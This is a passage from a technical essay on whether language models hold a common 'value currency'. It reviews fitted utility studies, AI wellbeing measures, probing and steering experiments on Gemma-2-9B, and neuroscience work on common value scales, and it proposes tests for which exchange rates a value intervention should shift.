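Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities affect the quality of a model's work. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said a win would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the prize. Entries written for a high-utility prize won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6.

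Larger gaps in utility brought no reliable gain in the quality of the models' work. The models had room to improve, since telling them to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8 percent. Prizes did have some effect, as work for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no prize.

This result limits what the fitted utilities can explain, but it doesn't refute a value currency, which need only determine choices between options, not how hard a model works. The utilities may summarise how a model answers one kind of question without acting as goals in its other work. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar pattern in 2026 experiments by Slama and colleagues, in which preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

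### A zero point for experiences

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) extends this approach from outcomes to a model's own interactions. Several of the Center's researchers also worked on *Utility Engineering*. The study covers 56 models (Gioino, 2026). Its central measure builds on the method of Mazeika and colleagues but is meant to capture "experienced utility", which Williams explains as the quality of an experience as it is lived.

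The Center for AI Safety combines several measures. Models rate their own happiness, calmness and other emotions from 1 to 7. The researchers use the models' preferences among past and future experiences to assign each experience a positive or negative utility. They also record the tone of a model's replies and whether it uses a tool to end the conversation. These measures agree more closely in larger models.

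We would expect that agreement if models had a value currency, but also if they had a shared value concept. A larger model may be better at recognising an abusive conversation, and so rate it lower, choose it less often and reply more gloomily. The study's "euphorics", inputs that the researchers optimised to win forced choices, also raised self-reported wellbeing and made replies more positive. Either explanation could account for this transfer too.

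The study also reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Forced choices between experiences don't determine where zero falls on the utility scale. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, set the average utility in each fit to zero. A meaningful zero requires comparing an experience with not having it. A researcher could ask the model whether adding a conversation to a set makes the whole set better or worse, or give it a way to leave. *AI Wellbeing* does the latter as a check and finds that models try to end bad experiences when they can.

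The project page for the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* lists average scores for types of conversation. Creative work scores +1.32, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to break the model's safety rules −1.63. Conversations with a user who makes violent threats score −1.33, and those with a user in crisis score −1.34. If these were amounts of a value currency, a model would be about as willing to leave the person in crisis as the person making threats. If it left the person making threats but stayed with the person in crisis, the scores would measure something like how distressing a conversation is, and some other consideration would determine the choice.

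### Why coherent choices support only an "as if" utility

Buchanan and Foster set out conditions for treating a model's token probabilities as stable preferences. For example, nearly all the probability should fall on the answers offered, and an option should keep its probability when its label changes. If a future model met all such conditions, had none of the problems above, and made choices that fitted one utility function in every format, it would choose *as if* it were maximising a utility, but it might not compute that utility.

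The reason is that anyone can construct the utility from the choices alone. Let g(x, y) be the log-odds of choosing x over y, with response bias removed. The choices are coherent in this strong sense if

g(x, y) + g(y, z) = g(x, z)

for all offers x, y and z. Pick any offer z as a reference point and define u(x) as g(x, z). Then g(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so u reproduces every choice probability. Nothing in the construction depends on how the model made its choices.

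Two charity models can have the same consistent exchange rates even if only one uses a common currency. The currency model assigns 6 units to an hour of tutoring, 3 to a textbook and 1 to a meal. The barter model instead uses a table of pairwise rates to convert the second offer into the good in the first offer.

| Offer | Currency model compares | Barter model compares | Ratio of second to first | More frequent choice |
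|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or 3 textbooks | 6 and 9 units | 1 and 1.5 hours | 1.5 | 3 textbooks |
| 1 hour or 5 meals | 6 and 5 units | 1 and 0.83 hours | 0.83 | 1 hour |
| 2 textbooks or 7 meals | 6 and 7 units | 2 and 2.33 textbooks | 1.17 | 7 meals |

If both models choose according to the ratio, with the same amount of noise, their choice probabilities are identical for every offer. But the number the barter model assigns to a textbook depends on the first offer. Three textbooks count as 1.5 when that offer is tutoring and as 3 when it is textbooks.

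A model is unlikely to store a separate exchange rate for every pair of 500 outcomes, so the results of Mazeika and colleagues make a more compact mechanism likely. That mechanism could be a currency, or a prediction of what a person, or the assistant character the model has learned to play, would choose. Keeling and colleagues similarly suggest that a model playing their game may represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate human behaviour, without itself being motivated by pain.

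Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. This counts against a barter model with only pairwise rates, because the activations came from processing each outcome alone, with no alternative to compare it with. But this also means the models were not making a choice, so the probes can't show whether the models use this information when they choose.

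## Whether an encoded magnitude governs the choice

Before asking whether a model uses the amounts that a probe recovers, a researcher can check whether those amounts match the model's choices between unlike goods. This three-step *readout test* applies the equality condition to a signal inside the model.

1. Vary the quantities on offer to find the indifference points. Suppose the charity model takes 1 hour of tutoring as often as 6 meals, and 3 hours as often as 18 meals.
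2. Present each offer alone and record the activations. During a choice, the activations also carry information about the other option and the coming answer, and a probe could pick up either.
3. Fit a probe to offers of meals, then apply it to tutoring without changing its weights or its constant. The readings for 1 hour and 6 meals should be equal, and so should those for 3 hours and 18 meals. Away from these points, the model should usually take the offer with the higher reading.

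A probe that had only learned to read numbers would fail, because it would give 3 hours the same reading as 3 meals.

It also matters that the probe is fitted to only one kind of good, because a probe fitted to several can combine values that the model keeps separate. Suppose the model stores the value of food in one activation, f, and the value of tutoring in another, g, so that six meals produce (6, 0) and one hour of tutoring produces (0, 6). A probe fitted to both goods would learn f + g and output 6 for each offer, even if the model never adds the two numbers. A probe fitted only to meals would learn f and output 0 for any amount of tutoring. If a later layer does add f and g, a probe fitted to meals at that layer would also work for tutoring, so a failure at one layer doesn't rule out a common scale at another.

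### From a shared region to a shared scale

Neuroscientists tested weaker requirements before they tested the scale itself. In 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people making purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. In all three categories, activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, rose with the value a person put on the item.

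This result fits a common currency but doesn't require one. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* makes the same point about overlapping value signals in general. Each point in an fMRI image reflects the average activity of many neurons. If equal numbers of food cells with activity f and money cells with activity g sit side by side, the scanner records roughly (f + g)/2. That average rises with the value of food and with the value of money, even though no cell responds to both.

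Two of Chib's co-authors and a colleague addressed this problem in 2013. They showed 13 people snacks, sums of money and trinkets, and asked them to bid from 0 to 4 euros for an 80 percent chance of getting each item. The researchers then removed the overall rise and fall in activity, which Chib's method had used, and trained classifiers to tell high-value from low-value items by the remaining pattern across neighbouring points in the brain. A classifier that relied only on cells specific to food should fail on trinkets.

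In one part of the vmPFC, a classifier trained on any one of the three categories could tell high value from low in the other two. Lower down, the researchers found one area whose patterns revealed only the value of food and another whose patterns revealed only the value of trinkets. The brain therefore appears to have both category-specific and shared representations of value.

A bid of zero required no button press, so the classifiers might have detected preparation for a movement. Leaving out the zero bids weakened the result, which then passed only a lenient statistical threshold. But the shared pattern also appeared in data from the 2009 experiment, where people pressed a button on every trial.

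A classifier that sorts items into high and low value doesn't compare amounts across categories. Average bids were €1.47 for food, €1.91 for money and €1.97 for trinkets, so "high" meant a similar sum in each. A pattern that encoded only an item's rank within its category could therefore have passed. A stricter test would sell snacks worth up to €4 and trinkets worth up to €40, and check whether the pattern for a €4 snack resembled the pattern for a €4 trinket or a €40 one.

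Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, had already tested the scale. Their participants, who had gone without food and water, made risky choices for money, food and water. Some choices were between options of the same reward type, such as a small drink for certain or a chance of a larger one. The researchers used these to estimate each person's values for that type, and used choices between different types to estimate the exchange rates. In the scanner, people chose only within a type, so the researchers could compare brain activity for food and money without showing both at once.

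Suppose a participant treats one snack as worth $4. Write b_snack for the rise in activity with each extra snack and b_dollar for the rise with each extra dollar. If activity is on a common scale,

b_snack = 4 × b_dollar

A region where b_snack and b_dollar are equal would respond to both rewards, but it would respond as strongly to $1 as to a snack, even though the person's choices imply that a snack is worth $4.

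A region around the hypothalamus mainly tracked the value of food, and the posterior cingulate cortex mainly tracked the value of money. The vmPFC and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, tracked both, but only the vmPFC showed a statistically significant common scale for the two. The striatum may also have one, since a non-significant result doesn't establish that its scales differ, but responding to both rewards wasn't enough to show it. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review of the evidence for a common currency, describes a similar finding, in which activity in the rear vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

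The 2011 and 2013 experiments rule out different alternatives. Separate food cells and money cells can pass a test of average activity if both use the same units, because their average, (f + g)/2, is then equal for any two offers of equal worth.

| What the cells encode | Activity rises with both goods (2009) | Classifier works across goods (2013) | Average activity fits the exchange rate (2011) |
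|---|---|---|---|
| Food in some cells, money in others, in the same units | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each offer relative to the best of its kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| How much attention a reward attracts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value on a common scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the objection that *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* raises against classifier studies that use only rewards. *Salience* is how much something matters, whether it is good or bad, and salient options draw more attention, arousal and preparation for movement. A €100 prize is more valuable and more salient than a €1 prize, so a salience signal would pass a rewards-only test for value whenever attention grows with value. A readout test therefore needs bad outcomes as well as good ones, because a €100 loss is about as salient as a €100 win but less valuable.

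### Neurons that respond to the value of a juice

Electrodes that record single neurons avoid the problem of averaging over neighbouring cells. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used them in monkeys in 2006, two years before their experiment with a third juice. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that was indifferent between one unit of grape juice and three of apple, choosing each half the time. Some neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex fired at about the same rate whichever it took. The same neurons also fired at matching rates for two units of grape and six of apple, another pair between which the monkey was indifferent.

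These neurons track the value of the juice the monkey chooses. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call them *chosen value* cells and distinguish them from *offer value* cells, which track the value of one particular juice on offer, and *taste* cells, which register which juice the monkey chose. Because a chosen value depends on the decision as well as on the offers, a chosen value cell could reflect a decision that other cells have already made rather than help make it.

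Offer value cells are better candidates for an input to the decision, but each follows only one juice, so a comparison needs readings from two groups of cells. Those readings also depend on the range of offers. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, a cell's firing rate rises in a straight line with value, and the slope is inversely proportional to the range of values in the current setting. Suppose, to simplify, that the rate is the quantity q divided by the largest quantity on offer, Q. If the monkey simply took the juice whose cells fired faster, it would be indifferent when

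q_A / Q_A = q_B / Q_B

q_B / q_A = Q_B / Q_A

The exchange rate would then depend only on the largest offers. If the experimenter doubled the maximum for B, the monkey would demand twice as much B for each unit of A. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found instead that changing the range did not change preferences. The paper concludes that the circuit corrects for the adaptation before the choice is made.

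A language model might adapt in the same way, representing 3 hours of tutoring as "a lot" in a prompt where the maximum is 3 and as "a little" where it is 30. Repeating the readout test at several layers with different ranges would show whether it does. If readings at an early layer shift with the range but readings at a later layer match the exchange rate across all ranges, the later layer is the better place to look for a currency.

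Pastor-Bernier and colleagues came closest to presenting each offer alone. In their main recordings, the alternative to each bundle of two juices was an empty bundle, so the monkey had only one real option to evaluate. They had separately measured which bundles the monkeys liked equally. In one measurement, a monkey gave up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.3 ml of grape.

Neither juice alone can explain the signal, as one neuron's responses show. The neuron responded about equally to two bundles that the monkey liked equally, and more strongly to a third that the monkey preferred. The third bundle contained less blackcurrant than one of the first two and less grape than the other. A neuron that tracked only blackcurrant, or only grape, would have responded less strongly to the third bundle than to one of the first two.

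Pastor-Bernier and colleagues counted a neuron as following preferences if its activity changed from one level of preference to the next but did not change significantly among equally liked bundles. Treating a non-significant difference as equality is lenient, since noise in a neuron's activity can hide a real difference. Requiring a clear change between levels partly makes up for this, because a very noisy neuron would fail that requirement.

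Single-neuron recordings and brain scans may not measure the same thing, however. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that scans often find value signals nearer the midline than recordings in monkeys do, and that few connections link the two areas. All of this evidence also comes from observing the brain, which doesn't establish whether the signals control choices. Ballesta and colleagues addressed that question by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex.

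### Pain and pleasure in Gemma-2-9B

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for a graded magnitude inside a language model as it made a choice. They recorded from the first 16 of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google. The task was the points game from Keeling and colleagues, in which picking 3 can bring pain and picking 2 can bring pleasure, with the intensity given in numbers or in words.

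A linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly by the first two layers. This is weak evidence of a value signal. Every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and the pleasure prompts have "pleasure" in its place, so a rule that checked for one word would do equally well. Bianco and Shiller's word-count baseline had a raw score of 0.259, which they reversed to 0.741 (guessing scores 0.5). Since one word is enough to separate the prompts, even the reversed score is low, which probably reflects a problem with the baseline.

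The intensity results are more directly relevant to a currency, which must represent amounts. Bianco and Shiller fitted probes to the numerical ratings and measured R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a probe explains. The highest R² was 0.814 for pain and 0.870 for pleasure.

Three features of the method limit what these figures show. Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the same prompts they had used for fitting, and say they make no claim about new ones. Each feeling had only ten numerical levels, while a probe has thousands of weights, so a linear formula could closely match even random ratings. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each figure is also the highest of 320, one for each combination of 16 layers, five token positions and four kinds of activation. The pain figure came from layer 15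 and the pleasure figure from layer 9, so they don't show that a single signal covers both.

The prompt contains the pain rating, so even a probe that scores perfectly on new prompts might be detecting the number 7 and not how bad a pain of 7 would be. A control could replace the pain with a raffle ticket numbered from 1 to 10. If the pain probe also predicted the ticket numbers, it would be detecting numbers rather than how bad the pain is.

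### The choices hardly varied with intensity

Before recording activations, Bianco and Shiller ran the game 50 times at each level of intensity to see how Gemma would choose.

| Consequence in the prompt | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in numbers | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in numbers | 97.8% | 0.8% |
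| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

Gemma gave up the extra point to avoid pain of any strength, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Because it already avoided the weakest pain as often as it could, its choices couldn't show whether it took intensity into account.

The pleasure results fit a common scale even less well. When pleasure was rated numerically, Gemma chose it over the extra point in 493 of 497 valid answers across all ten levels, so it usually gave up the point even for a pleasure of 1 out of 10. When pleasure was described in words, Gemma gave up the point in only one of 400 answers, so it almost always kept the point even when the pleasure was described as "exhilarating". A scale with one fixed value for each outcome would have to put exhilarating pleasure below a pleasure of 1 out of 10. More likely, the format of the prompt either affected the choice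 separately from the amount of pleasure or changed the value that Gemma assigned to the pleasure.

Probes can decode pain intensity across its whole range from the model's internal states, at least on the prompts used to fit them, but only the presence of pain and the format of the pleasure visibly affected the model's choices.

### What steering moved

Bianco and Shiller also tested whether a valence direction affects the answer. At a given layer, they subtracted the average activation for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts, scaled the result to length 1, and added multiples of it at the last token of the prompt. They measured the *margin*, the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3", which averaged 1.25 without steering.

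At layer 15, a push of +200 raised the margin to 2.19 and a push of −200 lowered it to −0.31. If the model had to answer either 2 or 3, it would choose 2 about 90 percent of the time with the positive push and 42 percent with the negative one, compared with 78 percent without steering. The 78 percent is odd because in every screening condition the model chose 2 either almost always or almost never. The average may combine prompts with large margins in opposite directions, or the steering prompts may have worked differently from the screening prompts.

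The margin at layer 15 didn't change for pushes between −2 and +2. This could mean that only pushes above some threshold have an effect, or that the effect grows steadily but is too small to see in this range. A straight line from no push to the result at +200 rises by 0.94, which gives a change of about 0.009 at a strength of 2. The margins Bianco and Shiller report are all multiples of 1/32, or about 0.031, so rounding would probably have hidden a change that small.

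At layer 13 the effect reversed. Pushing towards pleasure lowered the margin to 0.56, and pushing towards pain raised it to 1.81. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the role of the difference between pleasure and pain prompts changes from layer to layer. Whatever the reason, the difference between the two averages can't simply be an amount of value that later layers use in the same way at every depth.

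To check that the steering code worked, they also steered along the *output direction*, which is the list of weights that produces the logit for "2" minus the list that produces the logit for "3". At layer 15, pushes of +200 and −200 moved the margin to 51.1 and −57.9, which confirmed that the code worked. The output direction is defined without reference to pain or pleasure, yet its effect was roughly 40 to 50 times that of the valence direction, so how strongly a direction moves an answer is a poor guide to whether it carries value.

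Pushes of this size may also take activations well outside their normal range, as Bianco and Shiller acknowledge. In another test, they replaced the activations at the last token with the average for pleasure prompts or for pain prompts, which keeps the values more typical. The margin was 1.25 in both cases when they did this at layer 15. They also replaced all or part of layer 14's attention output, which is the information the layer gathers from other tokens. Steering this output had moved the margin by up to about 2, but replacing it with the pleasure average gave a margin at most 0.19 higher than replacing it with the pain average. That is equivalent to choosing 2 about 80 percent of the time instead of 77. Bianco and Shiller attribute the small effect to the information being spread over many places, so that replacing it in one changes little. That is plausible, but it means the experiment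 did not locate a magnitude that sets the choice.

### Pleasure was always on 2 and pain always on 3

Another problem with the design is that pleasure always came with answer 2 and pain with answer 3. A direction that separates the two feelings therefore also separates prompts that draw attention to "2" from those that draw attention to "3".

Suppose the activations for a prompt are

h = s·a + t·d + the rest

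where s is +1 for pleasure and −1 for pain, and t is +1 if the feeling comes with answer 2 and −1 if it comes with answer 3. The vector a is the part that depends on the feeling, and d is the part that depends on the answer. In every prompt with a feeling, s equals t. If the rest averages out, the difference between the averages is

(a + d) − (−a − d) = 2a + 2d

Steering along this difference pushes along d as well as a, and d could move the margin even if the feeling contributed nothing. If half the pleasure prompts attached the pleasure to 3, and half the pain prompts attached the pain to 2, t would average zero for each feeling and the difference would be 2a. The same confound affects another result from Bianco and Shiller, a correlation of about 0.985 between the position of activations along the valence direction and the answer logits. A direction that tracked only which answer the prompt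 singled out could produce this correlation.

Bianco and Shiller could also distinguish the two explanations with their existing prompts, by reporting the steering results separately for pain and pleasure prompts. If a push towards pleasure makes the model value the feeling in the prompt more highly, it will raise the margin in pleasure prompts by making answer 2 more attractive. In pain prompts it will lower the margin, because the pain will seem less bad and answer 3 will become more attractive. A push that only favours the answer "2" would raise the margin in both. The published steering results are averages over prompts, so the opposite effects of a real value signal would partly cancel.

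### A magnitude without a graded tradeoff

Gemma couldn't weigh pain against points if it kept no information about whether the pain was mild or excruciating. A probe that recovers the intensity on new prompts would show that it does keep this information, which would remove one objection to a currency. But Gemma could still be choosing in any of several ways that would all produce the choices Bianco and Shiller observed.

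Suppose three models all represent the intensity of pain accurately. The first refuses pain however many points it is offered. The second treats pain of any intensity as equivalent to losing 10 points. The third has a currency in which each level of pain is equivalent to losing 2 points. Answer 2 still earns 2 points, and the experimenter raises the number of points for answer 3 until the model chooses it half the time.

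| Pain for choosing 3 | Refuses all pain | Same cost for every pain | Currency that uses intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Never accepts | 12 points | 4 points |
| Level 3 | Never accepts | 12 points | 8 points |
| Level 6 | Never accepts | 12 points | 14 points |

In the original game, answer 3 earns 3 points, which is below every figure in the table. All three models would avoid the pain, and a probe would recover its intensity equally well in each. So Gemma's near-total avoidance isn't evidence against a currency either, because the model may give even the mildest pain more weight than one point.

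Larger point rewards would separate the three models and make the readout test possible. A researcher could fit a probe to prompts that offer only points, then apply it to prompts that describe only pain. In the currency model, the reading should fall by the value of 2 points with each level of pain. In the model with a flat penalty, a signal that matched its choices would fall by the value of 10 points at any level of pain, even though another probe could recover the exact intensity from the same activations.

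## What an intervention on value should change

Even if a probe's readings match the charity model's choices at every indifference point, the model could be computing those values without using them to choose. To test the control condition, a researcher has to change the reading for one good and measure what happens to the exchange rates. A common scale predicts which rates will move, by how much, and which will stay the same. Finding only that the model chooses tutoring more often isn't enough, because many interventions could have that effect.

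### The predicted shift

Suppose a model treats 1 hour of tutoring, 2 textbooks and 6 meals as equal in worth. A researcher then adds a value direction at the tokens that describe the tutoring, which raises the worth of an hour by half. If a meal is worth 1 unit, an hour goes from 6 units to 9, so it should now trade for 3 textbooks or 9 meals. A textbook should still trade for 3 meals, because the intervention changed the worth of neither. The new rates satisfy the multiplication rule, since 3 textbooks per hour times 3 meals per textbook is 9 meals per hour.

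If an hour of tutoring trades for 3 textbooks after the intervention but still for only 6 meals, no single new value for the hour can explain both rates. If the exchange rate between textbooks and meals also changes, the intervention has changed more than the value of tutoring.

Both of tutoring's rates rise by the same factor here only because utility grows with quantity in the same way for textbooks and meals. The logarithmic utility curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives the general rule:

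U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Suppose an hour has utility U_A and the push adds δ to it. If N_Y units of good Y matched the hour before the push and N′_Y units match it afterwards, then

a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y = U_A

a_Y ln N′_Y + b_Y = U_A + δ

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

a_Y ln(N′_Y / N_Y) = δ

N′_Y = N_Y × exp(δ / a_Y)

If the slope a_Y is 1 for both textbooks and meals, a δ of ln 1.5, or about 0.405, raises the matching quantities from 2 textbooks to 3 and from 6 meals to 9. If the slope for meals is instead 0.5, extra meals add less utility, so matching the same gain takes 13.5 meals, an increase by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. The gain in utility, δ, is the same in both comparisons even though the ratios differ, so a researcher who expected equal ratios would wrongly conclude that the model had no common scale.

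The researcher can make this prediction without estimating δ or the slopes. Suppose an hour trades for 3 textbooks after the push. The researcher then finds how many meals the model treats as equal to 3 textbooks without the push. With the shallower slope for meals, that number is 13.5, so the hour should trade for 13.5 meals after the push. Because this check relies only on equalities, it works even if the researcher has squared or otherwise stretched the scale.

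Choice probabilities provide another check. If the log-odds between two options equal the difference in their utilities, the push adds δ to the log-odds of choosing tutoring over any alternative. With a δ of 0.405, the model should choose the hour of tutoring 60 percent of the time, both against 2 textbooks and against 6 meals. This check assumes that both comparisons are equally noisy, while the check based on indifference points does not.

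The researcher should also test several quantities of tutoring. On the logarithmic curve, the push multiplies the worth of any amount by 1.5. A push could instead add a fixed 3 units to any offer the tokens describe. One hour would go from 6 to 9 either way, but 2 hours would go from 12 to 15 instead of 18. A common scale allows either pattern, as long as 2 hours trade for matching amounts of textbooks and meals after the push.

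The theory does not predict the size of δ, and a probe direction may produce only a small one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probe directions with Δμ, the difference between two average activations. To a first approximation, a push of a given length along a direction w changes the output in proportion to the cosine between w and Δμ. This cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46 for the probe directions, so most of each push went in directions that had little effect on the behaviour. If a shift has the right pattern across goods, its small size is therefore only weak evidence against a currency.

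### A test with conflicting values

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested a related kind of consistency on conflicts between values such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. In one conflict, a user asks for help knocking down a wasp nest, which sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. The method gives each value i a number λ_i on an axis shared by all the conflicts. A position z along that axis then predicts how far the model favours value i over value j:

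m_ij = (λ_i − λ_j) × z

These margins satisfy m_ij + m_jk = m_ik, as a common scale requires. Che and Wu could therefore predict the steering direction for a pair of values without labels from that pair. They steered Qwen2.5-7B both ways along the predicted direction for each of eight pairs, and another language model scored how far each response favoured one value over the other, from −100 to 100. Steering one way rather than the other changed the score by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions.

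All eight shifts were in the right direction, but this is less evidence for a common scale than it seems. The steering set the activations to a fixed position along one axis, so the λ values determined only which end of the axis favoured which value. At least seven of the eight pairs involved helpfulness or autonomy, and a single contrast between caution and compliance could account for the direction of most of those shifts. When Che and Wu steered with a direction from a different pair, the shift still exceeded 10 points in 86 percent of 90 comparisons. Steering that shifts nearly every pair can't show that one value has changed while the rate between two others has stayed the same.

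The method was less reliable for conflicts between two protective values. With ten pairs, it predicted the wrong direction for honesty against privacy and for fairness against privacy. Che and Wu also say they have not calibrated the magnitudes across pairs, and a test of exchange rates would need that calibration.

### Three effects on the choice curve

An intervention can change an exchange rate, a response bias or the amount of noise in the choice. With tutoring as good A and textbooks as good B, the choice model used earlier gives the log-odds of textbooks over tutoring as

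a0 + a1 log(qB/qA) ± a2

where the sign before a2 is plus when tutoring comes first and minus when textbooks come first.

Raising the value of tutoring lowers a0 and shifts the whole curve, so it takes more textbooks to reach an even split. A response bias changes a2, which moves the curve in opposite directions in the two orders. Noise shrinks a0 and the steepness a1 by the same factor, so the exchange rate stays the same.

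The table shows how often the model would choose the textbooks if it starts with an exchange rate of 2, a steepness of 4 and no response bias.

| What the push changes | 1 textbook per hour | 2 textbooks per hour | 4 textbooks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| Exchange rate rises from 2 to 3 | 1% | 16% | 76% |
| Bias towards the first option, tutoring first | 1% | 16% | 76% |
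| Bias towards the first option, textbooks first | 24% | 84% | 99% |
| Steepness falls from 4 to 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If the researcher always lists tutoring first, the response bias looks exactly like a higher worth for tutoring. Averaging over both orders removes that error, but the averages for the response bias are 13, 50 and 87 percent, which look like noisier choices. The researcher therefore needs to run both orders and also fit a2.

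Noise can also look like a change in worth if the researcher tests only one offer. At 4 textbooks per hour, the drop in steepness raises the share of choices for tutoring from 6 to 20 percent, as if tutoring had become more valuable. At 1 textbook per hour, it lowers that share from 94 to 80 percent. The researcher can see that choices have moved towards an even split only by testing offers on both sides of the indifference point.

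Steering can have this flattening effect in language models. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models that preferred one order of a phrase, such as "men and women" over "women and men". In each language, steering mainly changed how strongly a model favoured the order it already preferred. In Turkish, where the model preferred the reverse order, steering weakened that preference. In Japanese and Chinese, the probability of the preferred order was almost 1, and steering had little visible effect.

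A real change in worth can also appear in the fit as a response bias. If the researcher always pushes the first option, whichever good it contains, the push favours tutoring in half the prompts and textbooks in the other half, and the whole effect appears in a2. To change the exchange rate, the researcher has to push the same good in both orders.

### Pushing an answer instead of a value

Some interventions pass every check on exchange rates without changing any value. Suppose the model answers by naming the good it chooses, and the researcher adds δ to the logit for the word "tutoring". If u is each word's logit, the log-odds become

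tutoring over textbooks: u_A + δ − u_B

tutoring over meals: u_A + δ − u_C

textbooks over meals: u_B − u_C

Adding δ to the logit for tutoring raises tutoring by δ against both textbooks and meals, and leaves the rate between textbooks and meals unchanged. A higher worth for tutoring would produce the same pattern, because the final step of a language model subtracts one logit from another whatever the logits represent. Pushing along Bianco and Shiller's direction for the answer "2" was an intervention of this kind.

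*Hidden Commitment* (2026) steered a model along a direction associated with which of two documents it draws its answer from. Without steering, the model used the document labelled "doc2" in 51.5 percent of cases. Positive steering raised this to 74.7 percent and negative steering lowered it to 32.2 percent, while random directions left it between 51.0 and 52.3 percent. Positive steering switched 41 answers to that document and one away from it. Steering reliably changed the model's choice, but the experiment didn't include quantities to trade off, so it doesn't show that either document was worth more to the model.

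A constant δ isn't special to value either. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied how often Llama-3.1-8B answered as a given persona would, for example a narcissist. They combined steering with up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The log-odds of an answer that fitted the persona were close to

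a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the push, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are fitted numbers. The push adds a·m regardless of the number of examples, so a stronger push lowers the number at which the model switches to the persona. The formula predicted this switching point with a correlation of 0.97. Half the questions had "Yes" as the answer that fitted the persona and half had "No", so a tendency to say "Yes" can't explain the result.

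Bigelow and colleagues in effect measured an exchange rate between steering and examples. The rate followed a precise rule even though neither steering nor examples are goods, but the rule held only when the steering was moderate. This suggests testing a value direction at several strengths and looking for a range in which δ rises in proportion to the strength.

The researcher can tell a change in value from a push towards an answer by asking which option the charity should *give up*. Without the intervention, the model gives up the hour of tutoring half the time when the alternative is 2 textbooks. If the intervention raises the value of tutoring by a δ of 0.405, the model should give up the hour only 40 percent of the time. If it only favours the answer "tutoring", the model will name tutoring 60 percent of the time. Labelling the options with letters and swapping the labels would help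 too, but it wouldn't rule out a tendency to pick whichever option mentions tutoring.

### Electrical stimulation in monkeys

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem. In the orbitofrontal cortex, cells for grape juice sit beside cells for apple juice, so an electrode stimulates both and researchers can't raise the value of one juice alone. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) still found a way to predict a shift in the exchange rate in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*.

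Because these cells adapt to the range of values on offer, the same amount of extra firing represents more value when the range is wide. Let k be the extra firing as a share of the cells' full span of firing rates, and let R_A and R_B be the ranges of value for the two juices. The current should then add k·R_A to the value of every offer of A and k·R_B to the value of every offer of B.

Suppose one unit of A is worth V_A and one unit of B is worth V_B. If ρ is the exchange rate without the current and ρ′ the rate with it, then

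V_A = ρ V_B

V_A + k R_A = ρ′ V_B + k R_B

ρ′ − ρ = k (R_A − R_B) / V_B

For example, suppose a unit of juice A is worth 2 and a unit of juice B is worth 1. If the monkey sees up to 2 units of A and up to 10 units of B, the value ranges are 4 for A and 10 for B. A current that adds 5 percent of the firing span raises the value of an offer of A by 0.2 and an offer of B by 0.5. The exchange rate should fall from 2 to 1.7 units of B for one unit of A, which favours B, the juice with the wider range.

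Ballesta and colleagues tested this prediction in 97 sessions with two monkeys. In about half the trials, they applied a current of 50 microamperes (μA) while the two offers were on the screen. The exchange rate tended to move in favour of the juice with the wider range. Across sessions, the correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was at least 0.34. This correlation is moderate, but the formula also depends on k and V_B, which probably varied between sessions. The current didn't systematically change the steepness of the choice curve.

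The best evidence that the current changed value comes from 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions. Both sessions in a pair used the same two juices and electrode position, but different quantities of juice, so the difference in ranges changed. The current's effect on the exchange rate usually changed in the predicted direction. A current that only pushed the monkey towards one juice would have had the same effect in both sessions. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do for more valuable offers.

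However, each session used only two juices, so the experiment didn't test the strongest prediction of a common scale, which is that raising the value of one good changes its exchange rates with several others consistently.

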